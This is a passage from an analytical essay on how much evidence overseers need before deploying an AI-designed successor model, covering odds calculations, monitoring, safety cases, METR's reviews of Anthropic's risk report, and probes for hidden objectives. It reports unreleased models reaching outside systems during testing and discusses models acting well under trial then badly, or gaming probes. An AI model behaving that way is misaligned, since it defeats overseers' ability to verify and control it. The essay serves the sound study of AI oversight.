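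The board could instead accept a narrower claim, such as that the successor is safe for translating published documents on a computer with no network connection. This helps only if restricting the use reduces the potential loss much more than the gain. If the restricted use has a tenth of the gain and a ten-thousandth of the loss, the required odds fall to 1,000 to 1, which the existing evidence can exceed. The company must then prevent people from using the successor for anything else.

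Staged deployment may help little if the early stages differ from full release only in size. Releasing the successor to 1 per cent of users may reduce the gain and the loss in the same proportion, which leaves the required odds unchanged. A trial is more useful if people can detect a failure and reverse it before it does serious harm. If they could do so 99.1 per cent of the time, and a reversed failure did almost no harm, the expected loss would fall by a factor of about 111. This assumes that the monitoring does not share the tests' blind spots, and that the successor would not behave well during the trial and then badly once it had wider access.

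Reversal also has to be fast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An AI system that takes a billion actions a day would take about 400,000 more in that time, on top of those it took before anyone noticed the problem.

A different design might be easier to verify. Littlewood and Strigini recommend planning for both statistical testing and formal proof when designing a system. The company could put a small program between the successor and the outside world to block dangerous actions. As with the reactor's backup, a disaster would then require both an unsafe successor and a flawed program. If the chance of an exploitable flaw in the program were below 0.9 per cent, the board would reach odds of a million to one. This assumes that whoever specified the program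 knew which actions were dangerous, and that the AI system that designed the successor did not also write the program. If the program also blocked useful actions, the gain would be smaller and the required odds higher.

An overseer can combine these measures. A second check worth 11 to 1 and monitoring that prevents ten-elevenths of the loss would together supply a factor of 121, provided no single fault could defeat both.

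If none of this is possible, the board should refuse. It can do so without more evidence about the successor, but refusal protects people only if the company also keeps the successor away from work where it could do harm. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were already heavily using a model more capable than any the company had released.

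A refusal can be temporary. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during testing. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

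### If the figures are wrong by ten times

The prior and the error floor are both estimates. This table gives the best possible final odds, and the factor by which they fall short, if either is ten times higher or lower:

| Prior odds | Floor of 1 in 100 | Floor of 1 in 1,000 | Floor of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 90 to 1 (11,111) | 900 to 1 (1,111) | 9,000 to 1 (111) |
| 9 to 1 | 900 to 1 (1,111) | 9,000 to 1 (111) | 90,000 to 1 (11) |
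| 90 to 1 | 9,000 to 1 (111) | 90,000 to 1 (11) | 900,000 to 1 (1.1) |

The evidence falls short in every case, so the board should not accept the successor on the present evidence, even if both figures are too pessimistic. However, a remedy that supplies exactly a factor of 111 would be ten times too weak if either figure were ten times too optimistic, and 100 times too weak if both were. The prior could easily be too optimistic, because a successor designed by a more capable system may not resemble the eight earlier ones.

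Uncertainty about the floor also weakens the evidence. If the board thinks that floors of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, it has to average them, which gives 1 in 270. Most of that average comes from the 1 in 100 floor, and the best possible final odds fall to about 2,400 to 1.

The estimate of the loss matters just as much. If the loss from an unsafe successor were only 1,000 times the gain, odds of 9,000 to 1 would be more than enough.

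### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had to judge a similar claim about its own models in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models pose a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It says that two of these four arguments make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments having different weaknesses. Claude also reviewed the assessment, but it might share blind spots with the models being assessed.

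Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to review this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

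These judgements are compatible. Suppose that Anthropic's methods would report a low risk 95 per cent of the time when the risk was low and 60 per cent of the time when it was high. A report of low risk would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Someone could still believe that the risk was low because they thought the models incapable of causing a catastrophe, but this reason will weaken as models improve.

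Capabilities are also difficult to bound. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the risk report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR used other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Causing a catastrophe without being noticed is a different ability, but evaluators may have similar trouble finding tests hard enough to bound it.

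Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed parts of the review, but it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should let the team check more of the evidence directly.

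METR may not be fully independent of Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties could lead METR and Anthropic to make the same mistakes. METR's criticisms in October are some evidence that it doesn't simply adopt Anthropic's conclusions, but they don't show that it would notice a fault Anthropic had missed.

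### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has adopted a more formal way to set out such arguments. In September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

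By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on containing the model, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. When staff begin using the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to protect against large-scale misuse.

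This is a form of staged deployment in which the evidence can change from one stage to the next. It could be a good use of limited evidence, because a claim that a model can't escape its test environment may be easier to check than a claim about the model's aims. A written argument also lets reviewers look for assumptions that several safeguards share. But a safety case does not by itself raise the limit on how much evidence an overseer can gather, and the developer that writes it has a reason to present its system favourably.

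Even matching aviation's certification standards might not provide odds of a million to one. Littlewood and Strigini recall that in 1990 they paraphrased the aviation software standard's approach this way: a very low probability of failure is necessary, but since nobody can prove that a system achieves it, some other, insufficient method of certification will do.

### What behavioural tests can support

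Governments increasingly ask for evidence that AI systems have no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't establish this, because a model with a hidden objective can pass them all. They accept that such tests are often adequate for claims about bias, robustness or whether a model has a particular capability.

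They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. To see whether regulation depends on such claims, they examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access that its evidence assumes with the access outside evaluators usually get, and called any shortfall an audit gap.

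All seven examples that Seth and Sankarapu discuss in detail had some gap. They judged that evaluators couldn't close the gap in California's SB 53 with the tools now in wide use. Singapore's AI Verify had the smallest gap, because it breaks its principles into specific tests. Their ratings involve judgement, though, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text.

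They want regulators to say plainly what behavioural tests can establish, and to seek evidence from inside models for claims about hidden objectives. One source of such evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and falsely flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. An honest response was therefore about 20 to 99 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag is evidence of honesty. The upper figure would almost close the safety board's gap if it applied to a whole model and if the probe's errors were independent of the other tests' errors. Catching individual deceptive responses does not establish either condition.

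Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme for claims such as "this model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons". The developer would provide a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones cause the refusals. An independent verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment and publish the results, including any failures.

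The pilot's minimum standard for the probe is low for a high-stakes decision. It requires the probe to score a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one at least 95 per cent of the time. If the scores for each kind of response followed bell curves of equal width, a probe that just met this standard would catch only half of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The absence of a flag would then provide only about one bit of evidence that a response was honest. A more sensitive setting would make the absence of a flag stronger evidence but raise many more false alarms.

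Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that evidence from inside a model may also be fragile, which they consider the strongest objection to their proposal. For instance, a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. They hope agreement between the three methods will make this harder, but that again requires the methods not to share a fault. They think the simpler parts of the pilot are already practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet practical for the largest models. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

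Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is right about a model that hides its objective perfectly, but behavioural tests can still expose models that hide theirs less well. They say they would revise their position if, for example, evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

### Whether a shortfall should block deployment

In the worked example, the calculation supports blocking the successor until something closes the gap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company would similarly not deploy models that reached its "High" capability threshold until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Setting a rule in advance can stop a developer from relaxing its standard after seeing disappointing evidence. OpenAI's rule still leaves some room to do so because it doesn't specify how much assurance is sufficient.

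Anthropic has faced criticism for moving away from such rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that it had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company at the frontier can do much more to raise safety standards across the industry.

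This is a good reason to deploy only if refusing would lead to something worse. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same disaster. The board's successor has a chance of about 1 in 9,000. Deploying it would reduce the risk if that stopped the rival, but would add to the risk if the rival went ahead anyway. A developer that uses this argument therefore needs evidence about how its decision would affect its rivals.

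Others may reply that ordinary institutions act well without odds of a million to one. Courts convict people on weaker evidence, and aviation regulators have approved software whose required failure rate nobody could demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini consider it legitimate to set a looser requirement at the start of a system's life, as long as people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence.

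These institutions usually face smaller losses relative to the gains, and they can often limit the damage through appeals, recalls or repairs. Seth and Sankarapu add that aircraft and medical devices operate in conditions limited by physics or chemistry, and that engineers understand their failures better than those of advanced AI. The comparison supports accepting the successor if its worst failures would be similarly limited, but gives little support for accepting one that could do a million times as much harm as good.

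Some engineers object to numerical thresholds altogether. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect think it is infeasible to establish probabilities of design faults, and think that demanding such probabilities wastes resources and encourages self-delusion.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI progress illustrates the danger. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly said AI had accelerated its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company said the overall figure plausibly did exceed 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

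METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Readers have limited means of judging this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

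A decision should not depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, but refusing to use numbers would not remove the uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers who prefer other methods still have to argue that those methods would make accidents rarer, which is a claim about probability. They also think it useful when a calculation shows that the grounds for confidence are limited. The safety board's figures are too rough to distinguish 900,000 to 1 from 1,000,000 to 1, but good enough to show that odds of 9,000 to 1 fall well short.
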